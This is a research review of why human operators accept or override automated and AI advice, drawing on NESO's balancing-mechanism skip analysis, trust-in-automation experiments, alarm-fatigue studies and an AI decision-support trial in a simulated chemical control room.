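For each hypothesis, the analysts first measured the correlation between the suspected cause and skips. They then applied Granger tests, which check whether past values of one quantity improve predictions of another. Headroom, for example, could help predict skips even if a third factor drove both, so the analysts also compared more than 8,000 combinations of causal models. One technique, double machine learning, predicts both the suspected cause and the skip rate from everything else, then checks whether the unexplained parts are correlated.

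NESO rated each hypothesis weak, moderate or strong. A strong cause changes the skip rate by more than 2 percent, affects more than 5 percent of the skipped or out-of-merit energy, or has a correlation above 0.7. The corresponding thresholds for a moderate cause are 0.5 percent, 1 percent and 0.3. Where several measures applied, the analysts used their judgement. The table gives the ratings most relevant to engineers' decisions.

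| Rating | Suspected cause | NESO's conclusion or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Units providing mandatory frequency response | Method already changed |
| Strong | Units under contract to provide reserve | Account for their volume in future |
| Strong | Dearer energy accepted in a different dispatch zone | Monitor as software improves |
| Moderate | Advice from the older dispatch software | Monitor as software improves |
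| Moderate | Characteristics of the Open Balancing Platform | Keep monitoring |
| Moderate | Headroom kept for the daily peak | Investigate the units with a clear relationship |
| Moderate | Errors in wind forecasts | Investigate further |
| Moderate | Failed communication links with units | Measurable effect on skipped energy |
| Weak | Individual discretion | Refine the analysis and repeat it |
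| Weak | Difficult system conditions | No measurable relationship |
| Weak | Large or volatile frequency deviations | No measurable relationship |

Two of the strong causes are largely measurement errors. A unit under a reserve contract has been paid to keep some capacity free or to run when needed, so its price rank is a poor guide to how engineers should use it. NESO concludes that such limitations of the method had the largest impact of all the factors it examined. A learning system trained on these skips would learn to reproduce the measurement errors.

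The third strong cause is how the control room divides its work. NESO groups units into zones called North, South, Wind, Battery and Pumped Storage, to manage workload and to suit its dispatch algorithm. These zones don't match the places where the network is congested. Suppose the Battery zone has spare energy at £70 per MWh, but the control room instructs a gas plant in the South zone at £90. Because the ranking covers the whole country, the battery counts as skipped. Yet the gas plant may have been the cheapest option in its zone, and perhaps nobody compared it with the battery.

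The moderate rating for dispatch advice suggests that some departures from the merit order were not overrides, because engineers were following the software's advice. If so, training the software to avoid whatever engineers skipped would reinforce its own mistakes. NESO does not publish how many skips followed advice and how many went against it, which is the figure a designer would most need.

### Discretion, experience and security

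NESO found no measurable relationship between skips and either its indicators of difficulty or swings in frequency. If skips mostly reflected engineers' judgments about danger, they should cluster in difficult conditions. NESO did find a moderate relationship with headroom, the spare capacity that engineers keep before the daily peak so that they have options. The two results are compatible because careful engineers build up headroom in the afternoon, when the grid looks calm. The skips this causes are therefore recorded hours before conditions become difficult, alongside readings that show nothing wrong.

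NESO's method counts a battery as skipped, even at stage 6, when engineers hold it back for later reserve. NESO confirmed this at the January meeting after one participant remarked that speakers had often described this as an acceptable reason for a skip. The participant also objected, fairly, that NESO buys reserve services to guarantee that capacity, so it could buy more of them instead of holding back batteries. Whether a skip was prudent depends partly on how much reserve was already under contract.

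NESO rated individual discretion as a weak explanation, citing a minor relationship and clear limitations. An anonymised analysis of the engineers also found only a weak relationship between total experience and skips. The relationship was moderate for engineers with fewer shifts in the data, but NESO does not give its direction, so they may have skipped more or less than their colleagues. Averages based on a few shifts are also unreliable, since two windy nights could make one engineer look unusual.

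The weak ratings don't rule out engineers' judgement as a cause of skips, because comparing engineers detects only the ways in which they differ. If everyone in the control room learned to hold batteries in reserve before the evening peak, their records would look similar, and the shared practice would show up as an effect of headroom or of some property of batteries. The ratings are evidence against the simpler idea that a few stubborn or inexperienced engineers produce most of the skips.

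### Two ratings that changed in six months

NESO had presented some provisional ratings in January 2026. By July two of them had moved in opposite directions.

In January the analysts rated positive reserve (creating spare upward capacity) as a moderate cause and planned further work. In July they rated it weak, because detailed causal modelling had shown that the initial correlation with skips was "likely spurious". For example, evening demand might lead engineers to build up reserve and also increase skips for other reasons, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other.

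By contrast, NESO raised its rating of replacement energy as a cause. When a congested line forces NESO to turn down wind farms on one side, it has to buy power on the other side to make up the loss. In January NESO rated this cause weak, with the note "reject and move on". By July it had changed the rating to moderate and said the cause needed further investigation.

The rating scale had also changed. In written answers after the January meeting, NESO defined the three ratings by correlation alone and warned that the definitions might change. The July scale also took into account effects on the skip rate and energy volumes. Replacement energy's rating may have risen because of better evidence, the new scale or both.

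These changes are normal in an unfinished study, and NESO deserves some credit for publishing a reversal, but they show the risk of labelling skips automatically. A designer who used the January ratings to filter out "explained" skips would have removed those that coincided with positive reserve and kept those linked to replacement energy. With the July ratings, the designer would have done the reverse. NESO describes the relationships it found as often non-linear, intermittent or contradictory, and its attempt to model many causes together was inconclusive.

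### The battery owners' complaint

Companies that lose money when NESO passes over their units pushed for this analysis. In 2024, according to ESS News, leading battery developers signed an open letter claiming that the control room was ignoring large batteries in favour of more expensive gas plants. Early figures gave them some support. LCP Delta estimated that between January and July 2024 NESO skipped 81 percent of the battery offers and 77 percent of the battery bids that belonged in the cheapest set, compared with 46 percent of offers and 51 percent of bids across all technologies. NESO has since changed the method, so these figures aren't directly comparable with later ones.

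In its December 2024 response, NESO conceded that older systems had hindered its use of batteries. Engineers could instruct only a limited number of units at once, which favours one large gas plant over dozens of small batteries. The Open Balancing Platform, introduced a year earlier, lets them instruct hundreds of small units with a single command. Engineers also lacked a good view of how much energy each battery had left, and NESO expects new data from battery owners to improve this. Choosing gas under those conditions might have been reasonable, but the same choice could be a mistake with better equipment.

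Owners also object that NESO may leave too much out of the count. Modo Energy (2025), a firm that analyses battery markets, asked how much energy NESO deems infeasible only because its current systems can't reach it. For instance, if the method excludes a battery behind a congested line because the software can't dispatch it, the statistics omit a failure of the software. In the frequency-response example, by contrast, the skip rate was too high because NESO had excluded too little.

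Outside figures for this summer look much worse than NESO's. According to Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB*, NESO took 5 percent of in-merit battery offers in August 2026. NESO reported skipping 45 percent of battery offers in July, which implies that it took 55 percent. The one-month difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and much of it presumably comes from different rules about which offers count.

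The financial effect of skips on batteries is less clear than the complaint suggests. According to LCP Delta, skips reduced batteries' earnings from offers by about £6.5 million over nine months of 2025, but also reduced what they paid for energy through bids by about £8.4 million. Their net revenue in this market was therefore slightly higher than it would have been without skips. However, a battery that misses a chance to charge cheaply has less energy to sell later, and LCP Delta cautions that its figures do not measure profit.

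At the January meeting, many owners asked for batteries to have the same skip rate as fossil-fuel plants. Dyke (2026), in *Skip Rate Reduction Target*, declined to set a target for each technology, though NESO still publishes a rate for each. Equal rates would not clearly show fair treatment. A battery can respond within moments and may be worth more in reserve than a gas plant already running, though the owners have an interest in playing down that value.

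NESO has a stake in how its decisions are explained, because it reports the skip rate as a measure of its own performance. It also decides which energy counts as feasible, supplies the data, rates the explanations and commissioned LCP Delta's check. The published outcomes give a rating for each hypothesis but no individual coefficients or margins of error, so outsiders can't tell how close a weak rating came to being moderate. However, NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum 28 January 2026 Summary and Next Steps* (2026) notes that it released the acceptance data in February, which lets owners reproduce the costs and look up their own units. NESO's findings also put much of the blame on its own software and methods, a conclusion an organisation may be reluctant to publish about itself.

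## How do trust, self-confidence and habit affect the choice to take over?

Plant records seldom show whether an operator took over out of distrust, self-confidence or habit. In a laboratory, researchers can make the controller fail, ask people how much they trust it, and see who takes over. Psychologists have done this since the 1980s, mostly with students and a simulated plant that pasteurises milk.

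### The pasteurisation plant

Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes a rebuilt version of the plant. Raw milk flows from a main vat through a pump to a heater, and a valve beyond the heater sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat as product. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat. The participant sets the steam by hand, but can either type in target flow rates for the pump or leave the pump to an automatic controller. The score is the share of milk leaving the main vat that ends up properly pasteurised. If the main vat runs empty, the plant crashes.

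*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with the original plant. Jieun Lee's comparison with this work lists six male engineering students, who could earn a bonus and trained for at least seven sessions before the faults began. Some faults affected the pump's control, so that it delivered a different flow from the one requested. Others affected only its display, which showed the wrong flow.

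In the rebuilt version, the pump either delivered the exact amount set by the participant or the controller, delivered 10 percent too much, or missed by a random amount. Its display was either accurate, 10 percent too high, or randomly wrong. Combining these gives nine plants, and every participant ran all nine. After each run, participants rated their trust in the pump by marking a 100-millimetre line.

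### What lowers trust

Muir and Moray found that participants based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence significantly reduced trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Participants used automation they trusted and preferred manual control when they distrusted it. A harmless fault can therefore lead to a series of overrides that can't be explained by the plant's output.

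Participants who distrusted one function of a component also came to trust its other functions less, but their trust in other components and systems did not fall. Jieun Lee found something similar in a later experiment with engineering students. When the pump's display was randomly wrong, average trust in the pump's control fell from 81 to 69, although the display fault did not change how the pump responded. Participants followed the pump's flow through that display, and people have some reason to trust a controller less when they can't check it. In a real plant, a single faulty gauge might lead operators to refuse an advisor's sound recommendations along with its bad ones.

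Trust also takes time to adjust to events. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an early experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray in which participants ran two pumps and a heater for 50 trials, with pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust fell more after failures than it rose after successes. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports that even a temporary fault affected trust over several trials. Operators may therefore keep refusing to use the automation after engineers have repaired the fault.

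Evidence conflicts on whether distrustful operators are better at catching danger. Muir and Moray found that participants watched automation less closely the more they trusted it, which suggests that sceptics should notice more. But Lee and See (2004) cite an experiment with the opposite result in their review, *Trust in automation*. People who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, compared with 18.7 percent for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but say this needs more research.

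### Trust minus self-confidence

Operators deciding whether to take over weigh their trust in the controller against their self-confidence, meaning their belief in their own ability to control the plant manually. John Lee's experiments therefore asked participants about both. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin, 2016) summarises Lee and Moray's 1994 finding that people often forgo automation when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in it.

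The model behind this result predicts how much of a trial a person will spend in automatic control. In simplified form it is

U(t) = a·U(t−1) + b·[T(t) − S(t)] + B + e(t)

where

- U(t) is the percentage of trial t spent in automatic control, and U(t−1) is the same figure for the previous trial;
- T(t) and S(t) are the person's ratings of trust and self-confidence;
- a measures how strongly people carry on as before, and b how strongly they respond to the difference between the ratings;
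- B is a fixed personal leaning towards or against automation;
- e(t) is whatever the other terms fail to explain.

Suppose two operators receive the same safe recommendation to use less steam, and treat U as the chance that each will leave it in force. Both rate their trust in the advisor at 7 out of 10. Anna rates her self-confidence at 5 and accepted 80 percent of recent recommendations. Ben rates his at 9 and accepted 20 percent. With invented values of a = 0.7, b = 5 and B = 15, the model gives

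Anna: 0.7 × 80 + 5 × (7 − 5) + 15 = 81 percent

Ben: 0.7 × 20 + 5 × (7 − 9) + 15 = 19 percent.

The recommendation is equally safe for both operators, and they trust the advisor equally. If Ben had been accepting 80 percent of recommendations until now, his figure would be 61 percent, even with the same trust in the advisor and the same self-confidence.

The first term also prolongs the effect of a fault. If a fault lowers Anna's trust to 3 for a single trial, her acceptance falls from 81 to 62 percent. It recovers to only 68 percent in the next trial and 73 percent in the one after, even though her trust has returned to 7.

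In John Lee's thesis, the model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. Another experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the personal leanings matched participants' general attitudes towards automation. The fit is impressive, but it reflects all the model's terms together. People who carry on as before are easy to predict from their previous trial, so it doesn't show how much trust and self-confidence contribute.

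Jieun Lee made a more direct comparison, using ratings from ten engineering students in nine plants each, or 90 cases. Participants spent 31 percent of their time in automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and 25 percent when their self-confidence exceeded their trust. Jieun Lee considers this clear evidence that self-confident participants prefer manual control. However, the gap is only six points. In the eight cases where the ratings were equal, the figure was 18 percent, although the model predicts a figure between the other two. The comparison also leaves out each person's previous choices, so it doesn't test the full model.

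In the same data, participants still said they trusted the pump in 35 of the 49 cases in which their self-confidence was higher. This result matters more for anyone who wants to learn from overrides, because taking over in such a case doesn't mean that the person thinks badly of the controller.

Researchers still treat trust and self-confidence as central to these choices, as in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025). Workload and risk also matter, and Parasuraman and Riley (1997) warn that the use of automation is hard to predict because such factors interact and people differ widely. Lee and See add that an operator who trusts a controller and intends to use it may lack the time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

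### Staying in manual control

The strongest laboratory evidence on habit comes from *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), which examined what participants did before severe accidents in the simulated plant. Participants switched to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when a disturbance made manual control difficult. The rest continued by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

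Engaging the automatic controller took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so the effort of switching doesn't explain why participants stayed in manual. Lee and Moray conclude that participants were biased towards persisting with manual control. Staying in manual was the hazard in these runs, so a learning system that treated time in manual as evidence against the automatic controller would have learned to use automatic control less in situations where it might have helped.

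Habit is only one possible explanation. Participants may have misread the problem. It is fairly obvious when an automatic controller stops working, but a person struggling to control the plant by hand may blame their last command and try a better one. Self-confidence may also have been the cause, if participants believed they could recover. Or they may have been reluctant to hand a disturbed plant to a controller they had never seen handle such a disturbance. Refinery crews switch off advanced control in upsets for a similar reason.

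The comparison between the two kinds of fault is also uneven. Staying in automatic was useless once automatic control had become impossible, whereas manual control still seemed like it might work. If habit alone explained participants' choices, people should also stay with a partly faulty automatic controller. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a preference for manual control than of a general tendency to stay in the current mode.

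Data from Jieun Lee suggest that people can settle into either manual or automatic control. Among the nine students whose results counted in the first experiment, three ran the pump only by hand and three only in automatic. Average automatic use stayed between 60 and 68 percent in all nine plants, while average trust ranged from 73 to 85. Most of these participants evidently chose a mode and kept to it regardless of the fault. This may be partly because they didn't notice the faults, since several participants couldn't identify the errors, and even those who knew something was wrong couldn't tell control errors from display errors.

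What people say they will do is also an unreliable guide to whether they will take over. After their first run with the automatic controller, 10 of 11 engineering students said they would like to use it, but 6 of the 11 then ran the pump by hand in the main experiment.

Override records are hard to interpret in practice because one decision can produce hours of data. If an operator switches to manual at nine in the morning and stays there until noon, a log that samples the mode once a minute will contain 180 entries for a single decision to take over.

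### Attempts to repeat the experiments

In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) used the rebuilt plant to repeat Muir and Moray's work on how trust develops. Their experiment matches the first one in Jieun Lee's thesis. Muir and Moray had found that people's overall trust depended at first on faith, the expectation that the machine would cope with future situations, then on dependability, and finally on predictability. In the replication, dependability was the best predictor throughout.

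Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) also failed to find the original order in two experiments, reported in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* The experiments are not fully independent evidence, because the second appears to be the engineering-student experiment in Jieun Lee's thesis. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the 2021 attempt as failed in its entry for *Trust in automation. Part II*.

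That verdict is about the order in which trust develops, which matters little for interpreting overrides. How often people used the automation matters much more, and it varied widely between experiments. The figures below come from Jieun Lee's thesis, except for the first correlation, which Muir and Moray describe only in words.

| | Original study | Replication | Engineering students |
|---|---|---|---|
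| Participants analysed | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Bonus for performance | Yes | No | No |
| Time in automatic control | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Average score | 97 | 94 | 87 |
| Correlation between trust and automatic use | High and positive | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Participants spent 88 percent of their time in manual control in the original study and 36 percent in the replication, although the plant was nearly the same and the kinds of fault were the same. Someone who counted manual control as evidence against the controller would have judged the controller far worse in the original study than in the replication.

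Lee, Yamani and colleagues suggest that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s. That can't be the whole explanation, because the engineering students were also recent participants and used automatic control less than half as much. Jieun Lee offers a second explanation based on interviews: participants in the replication found the task hard and expected the automatic controller to score better than they could. That would fit the model's self-confidence term, although the experiment did not measure self-confidence. The bonus, the participants' training and the plant's default settings may also have mattered. With so few participants, a few people's preferences could account for much of the difference. For example, if three of the nine students had switched from always automatic to always manual, the average would have fallen by 33 points.

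The replication gave stronger support to the original finding about harmless faults. A randomly wrong display lowered average trust from 83 to 75 without significantly changing the score. When a pump always delivered 10 percent too much, scores were about four points lower than with random control errors, but trust was not significantly lower. Participants' trust thus responded more to how the pump appeared to behave than to how much its faults lowered their scores.

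Trust and use are less strongly linked than the original study suggested. With a correlation of 0.31, differences in trust account for about a tenth of the variation in use, and a correlation of 0.09 is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. The replications didn't include disturbances that made manual control difficult, so they don't test Lee and Moray's finding about persistence.

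None of these experiments shows how often such overrides occur in a real plant. The students knew that nobody could get hurt, and they had only hours of experience with the plant, while operators have years. It is also unclear whether professionals would override more or less often than students. Lee and See cite one study in which pilots, who are used to automation, relied on it more than students did, but they also cite field research in paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers. In that research, operators who had already worked with computers were more accepting of the controllers. An operator's willingness to override may therefore depend on past work experience as well as the current recommendation.

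### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

Forecasting researchers have found a reaction similar to the one Muir and Moray saw in their participants. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, and called this algorithm aversion. Later researchers have often observed it even where the algorithm forecasts better than people do. If plant operators react the same way, one visible mistake could lead them to refuse many good recommendations.

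Explaining how an algorithm works may do little to reduce people's reluctance to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people online to forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day, and offered a bonus for accuracy. The researchers let everyone use a statistical model and told them that its average error was 80 bicycles. Some participants also saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's forecasts.

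Most participants had to decide once, before making any forecasts, whether to use the model. Of those who had seen the graphs, 63.9 percent chose it, compared with 60.2 percent of those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The graphs may have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. They also showed only the model's general logic, not the reasons for a particular forecast. Bohlen and colleagues did not check whether participants had studied them.

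The experiment also doesn't test whether an explanation can restore trust after a failure, because participants made their choice before seeing the model make any mistakes. An operator who has watched an advisor upset the column might respond differently to a good explanation of what went wrong.

Letting people change the forecasts had a much larger effect. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unaltered, 51.1 percent chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 percent did, which agrees with an earlier result from Dietvorst and colleagues. The option also improved accuracy, because more people used the model and it usually forecast better than they did. The average error was 128 bicycles when participants could not adjust the forecasts and 110 when they could.

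Bohlen and colleagues report that most departures from the model's forecast increased the error. But 68 of the 280 participants beat the model overall, and all but one of them had access to its forecasts, so some people did find and correct its weaknesses.

Forecasting bicycle rentals in a single online session is very different from running a distillation column, but the result raises a problem for the "edit" button on an industrial advisor. If operators accept more recommendations when they can alter them, adding the button will reduce outright refusals and fill the log with small changes without improving the advisor. Some of those changes will correct real errors, but operators will make others to keep some control over the decision.

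## Do fatigue, workload and repeated alerts change how often operators say no?

Tiredness and workload can change within a shift, while an operator's self-confidence may stay much the same for months. The same person might refuse a recommendation at four in the morning and accept it at ten. "Fatigue", the usual name for the cause, covers at least four conditions that affect overrides differently.

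| Condition | What it is | What it predicts for overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness | Too little sleep, or work at an hour when the body expects it | More of whichever response takes less effort, until the operator has rested |
| High workload | Too many tasks for the time available | Hasty decisions and more proposals left to lapse, for as long as the busy period lasts |
| Weariness with repetition | An alert loses its effect as it becomes familiar | Refusals of a new kind of alert increase over the weeks, even if the alert is always correct |
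| Learned disregard | False alarms teach people that the system is often wrong | Refusals increase with the share of false alarms, however well rested the operator is |

A designer who confuses operator fatigue with distrust of an inaccurate advisor will choose the wrong remedy, either improving the advisor's accuracy when operators need sleep or giving them more rest when the advisor is inaccurate.

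### Why tiredness can push either way

A tired operator tends to take the option that needs less effort, which may be accepting or refusing the advice, depending on how the plant has set up the advisor.

Let v be the money an operator expects the plant to gain from a proposal. Accepting it takes a minutes of work and refusing it takes r minutes. Let k be the value the operator puts on avoiding one minute of work, which rises with tiredness. The operator accepts if

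v > k·(a − r).

Suppose k is £10 per minute when the operator is rested and £30 per minute when tired. In one plant, approving a proposal requires three minutes of checks and refusing it takes a click, so a − r = 3. If the operator expects a proposal to save £60, they will accept it when rested, because the saving exceeds 3 × £10 = £30, but refuse it when tired, because the saving is less than 3 × £30 = £90.

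In another plant the proposal runs by default, and stopping it requires a three-minute written explanation, so a − r = −3. The operator expects the proposal to lose £60. A rested operator stops it because −60 is below their threshold of −30, but a tired one lets it run because −60 is above their threshold of −90. Tiredness therefore adds a mistaken refusal in the first plant and a mistaken acceptance in the second. These numbers are invented, but for the same reason a rise or fall in overrides at night would be hard to interpret without knowing whether accepting or refusing takes longer.

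### False alarms and the "cry wolf" effect

Designers of alarm systems usually set thresholds very low, so that few dangerous events go unnoticed. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that most of the resulting alarms are false, and that people may then respond more slowly or less often. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly half when half were true. The other 10 percent responded to every alarm or to none.

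If a person can't tell true alarms from false ones and matches their response rate to how reliable they think the system is, their refusals carry no information about any particular alarm. Suppose that 75 of 100 alarms are true and the person answers 75 at random. About 19 of the 25 ignored alarms will be true, so roughly three-quarters of the refusals are wrong. The person would have done better to answer every alarm.

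People who can check an alarm against other information do much better. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. The students had to judge whether its value had left a permitted range, which happened in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group had no help, and the others had an automatic aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure.

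One version of the aid was always correct. The other two were each correct in 48 of the 80 trials, but all 32 errors were false alarms in one version and missed failures in the other. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Time to respond to a true alarm | True alarms accepted | False alarms accepted | Missed failures that students caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
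| Perfect | 0.41 seconds | 96% | None occurred | None occurred |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 93% | 35% | None occurred |
| Prone to misses | 0.37 seconds | 100% | None occurred | 95% |

False alarms made students about four times slower to respond to true ones. They were also slower than the group with no aid, which took 0.91 seconds on the corresponding trials. But the students still accepted nearly all the true alarms. The acceptance rates imply that each student refused about 24 of 72 alarms and was right to refuse about 21 of them, or 88 percent. The cry wolf effect appeared mainly as a delay, apparently because students double-checked the gauge before answering. A log of only "accept" or "reject" responses would not have recorded that delay.

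Students using the aid that raised false alarms also told failures from normal readings less accurately than students without any aid, and they followed the target less well even in trials where the aid raised no alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses and may come to regard the whole system as error-prone. Override records have a similar imbalance because operators can refuse a needless proposal, but they have nothing to refuse when an advisor fails to propose a necessary action.

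Evidence from working air traffic controllers casts doubt on how general the effect is. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned of aircraft coming too close together. Of these alerts, 47 percent were false, but facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or late responses to true ones. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

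A controller who has already turned an aircraft may do nothing when the alert arrives, so logging software could record the alert as ignored even though the controller agreed with it. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts in en-route control centres were nuisances, based partly on how often and when controllers responded. By such a measure, an alert about a real conflict could count as a nuisance if the controller had already dealt with it.

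Research on drivers is also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports one experiment in which participants ignored warning sounds whether or not they were reliable. Other simulator studies have found that drivers comply less with systems prone to false alarms.

These results make more sense if people's responses depend on whether they can see the hazard for themselves. Controllers had the radar picture and Dixon's students had the gauge. Plant operators usually have trend graphs and several minutes to look at them, so their refusals should be better informed than random matching when the plant is quiet. When forty alarms sound at once, they may have little more to go on than the advisor's past record.

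### AI advice in a simulated control room

The closest experimental evidence on workload comes from the simulated formaldehyde plant. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 92 participants in four groups. The first group had paper procedures and unranked alarms, the second had paper procedures and alarms ranked by urgency, the third had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also received suggestions from an AI system.

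*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compares 23 people without AI support with 25 who had it. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 47 people in what appear to be the same two groups, so the papers amount to a single experiment.

The AI system used a probabilistic model of the plant to diagnose the fault and recommend a range for a setting, and a learning algorithm to choose an exact value. If the algorithm's value fell outside the range, the system showed only the range. Participants faced three faults: a failed pressure controller, a failed nitrogen supply, and a failed temperature controller that also required help from a worker outside the control room.

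With AI support, participants' average reaction time was 61 percent shorter for the pressure fault and 76 percent shorter for the nitrogen fault. It was 38 percent shorter for the temperature fault, though this could be due to chance. For the temperature fault, the system first advised participants to switch to manual and change the setting, but this did not solve the problem and they then had to call a supervisor. Abbas and colleagues found little difference between the groups in how serious the final consequences were, so quicker reactions did not clearly make the plant safer.

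The effect of AI support on workload is weaker than Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest in their summary, where they write that the system can reduce it. Overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly, and only frustration, one of its six components, was clearly lower. Heart rate was also lower with AI support, but the result was borderline. Abbas and colleagues do report a lower task load, from an analysis that averaged each person's results over the scenarios.

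Situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, was worse with AI support. The researchers stopped participants at several points to ask what was going on and what they intended to do, and the group with AI support scored significantly lower. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference when participants rated their own awareness afterwards, so people may not have noticed the loss. The abstract by Abbas and colleagues mentions increased awareness, but the paper's results show a decrease for the AI group.

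This matters for overrides because an operator who understands less of what is happening has fewer grounds for refusing bad advice. AI support could therefore reduce refusals even if the advice is no better. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers did not plant dangerous values among the suggestions. Also, within the AI group, people who acknowledged more suggestions had higher awareness, possibly because attentive participants were better at both.

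Time pressure seems to have made some participants more willing to accept advice. Many preferred the familiar on-screen procedures, but Amazu and colleagues saw some turn to the AI when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure. Following the AI then took less effort. High workload would therefore have reduced refusals in this control room, but the drop would not have meant that participants found the advice more convincing.

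Other participants gave up on the AI when its suggestions seemed to conflict with the procedures. Sometimes there was no real conflict, because the AI was showing a shortened version of the same steps. Someone who tried to follow both could easily lose track of the next step. A refusal in such a case points to a confusing display, and the advice may have been sound.

Several apparent refusals were unintentional. Participants often forgot to acknowledge a suggestion, and several did not notice at first that one had appeared. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. In a plant's records, that slip could be mistaken for the strongest objection an operator can make.

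Participants also disregarded human advice during the temperature fault, when none of them followed the supervisor's instruction to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone. Amazu and colleagues think the number of other alarms overwhelmed them. If software had given the same instruction, a designer might have read their behaviour as distrust of AI.

### Repeated alerts in medicine

The best measurements of how people respond to repeated alerts come from clinics, where software logs each alert and the response to it. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The software issued about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

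The median clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug warnings, which left almost no room for a further fall, so the clearest results concern the reminders. (Whether clinicians were right to override so many drug warnings is a separate question.)

Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. This is a relative fall, so an acceptance rate of 20 percent would become 14 percent. Separately, acceptance fell by a relative 10 percent, which would take 20 percent to 18 percent, for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

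Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits did not accept fewer reminders. The study also did not find that clinicians accepted reminders less often as the reminders got older. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination had acceptance that peaked early and then fell, and patients who came late in the season had probably already been to another provider.

Six reminders are too few to confidently rule out weariness with repetition. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. They think their own results are better explained by complex work combined with many uninformative alerts, which makes the useful ones harder to pick out. But they did not directly measure usefulness and assumed that repeats were less informative. Clinicians who received more drug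 warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which fits poorly with the idea that alerts crowd each other out. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many medicines.

Limited time could also cause much of the 30 percent fall. If a clinician has time to act on exactly one reminder per visit, the acceptance rate is 33 percent with three reminders and 25 percent with four, a relative fall of a quarter. This clinician isn't weary of alerts and may agree with all of them, but the log doesn't show whether a reminder was put off for lack of time or refused because the clinician disagreed with it.

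Clinicians' first response to an alert strongly predicted their later ones. If they overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88 percent of its repeats for that patient, compared with 52 percent if they had accepted it. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9 and 58 percent. Many of the later overrides probably had the same reason as the first, such as a patient not wanting the vaccine.

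Repeated refusals could accumulate much faster with an industrial advisor. It might propose the same cut in steam every five minutes, and the operator might refuse each time because the pump at the bottom of the column is leaking. If the repair takes three hours, the log will contain 36 refusals with a single cause, just as one switch to manual can account for hours of log entries.

### What does not carry over to a plant

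The percentages from the clinics are not estimates for control rooms. A clinician who dismisses a vaccination reminder can usually deal with it at the next visit, while a distillation column keeps changing whether or not the operator answers the advisor. Clinicians also move from patient to patient and may never learn what a refusal led to. An operator watches one process for a whole shift and may see the result within the hour, so operators have a better chance to learn when the advice is good.

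Repeated advice in a plant can also reflect new information, whereas a repeated reminder about a missed blood test is much the same each time. If an advisor proposes 353 kelvin twice in an afternoon, it may have recalculated the figure from new measurements, so the second proposal could be right even if the first was wrong. An operator who refuses the second proposal out of habit makes a mistake that has no close equivalent in the vaccination example.

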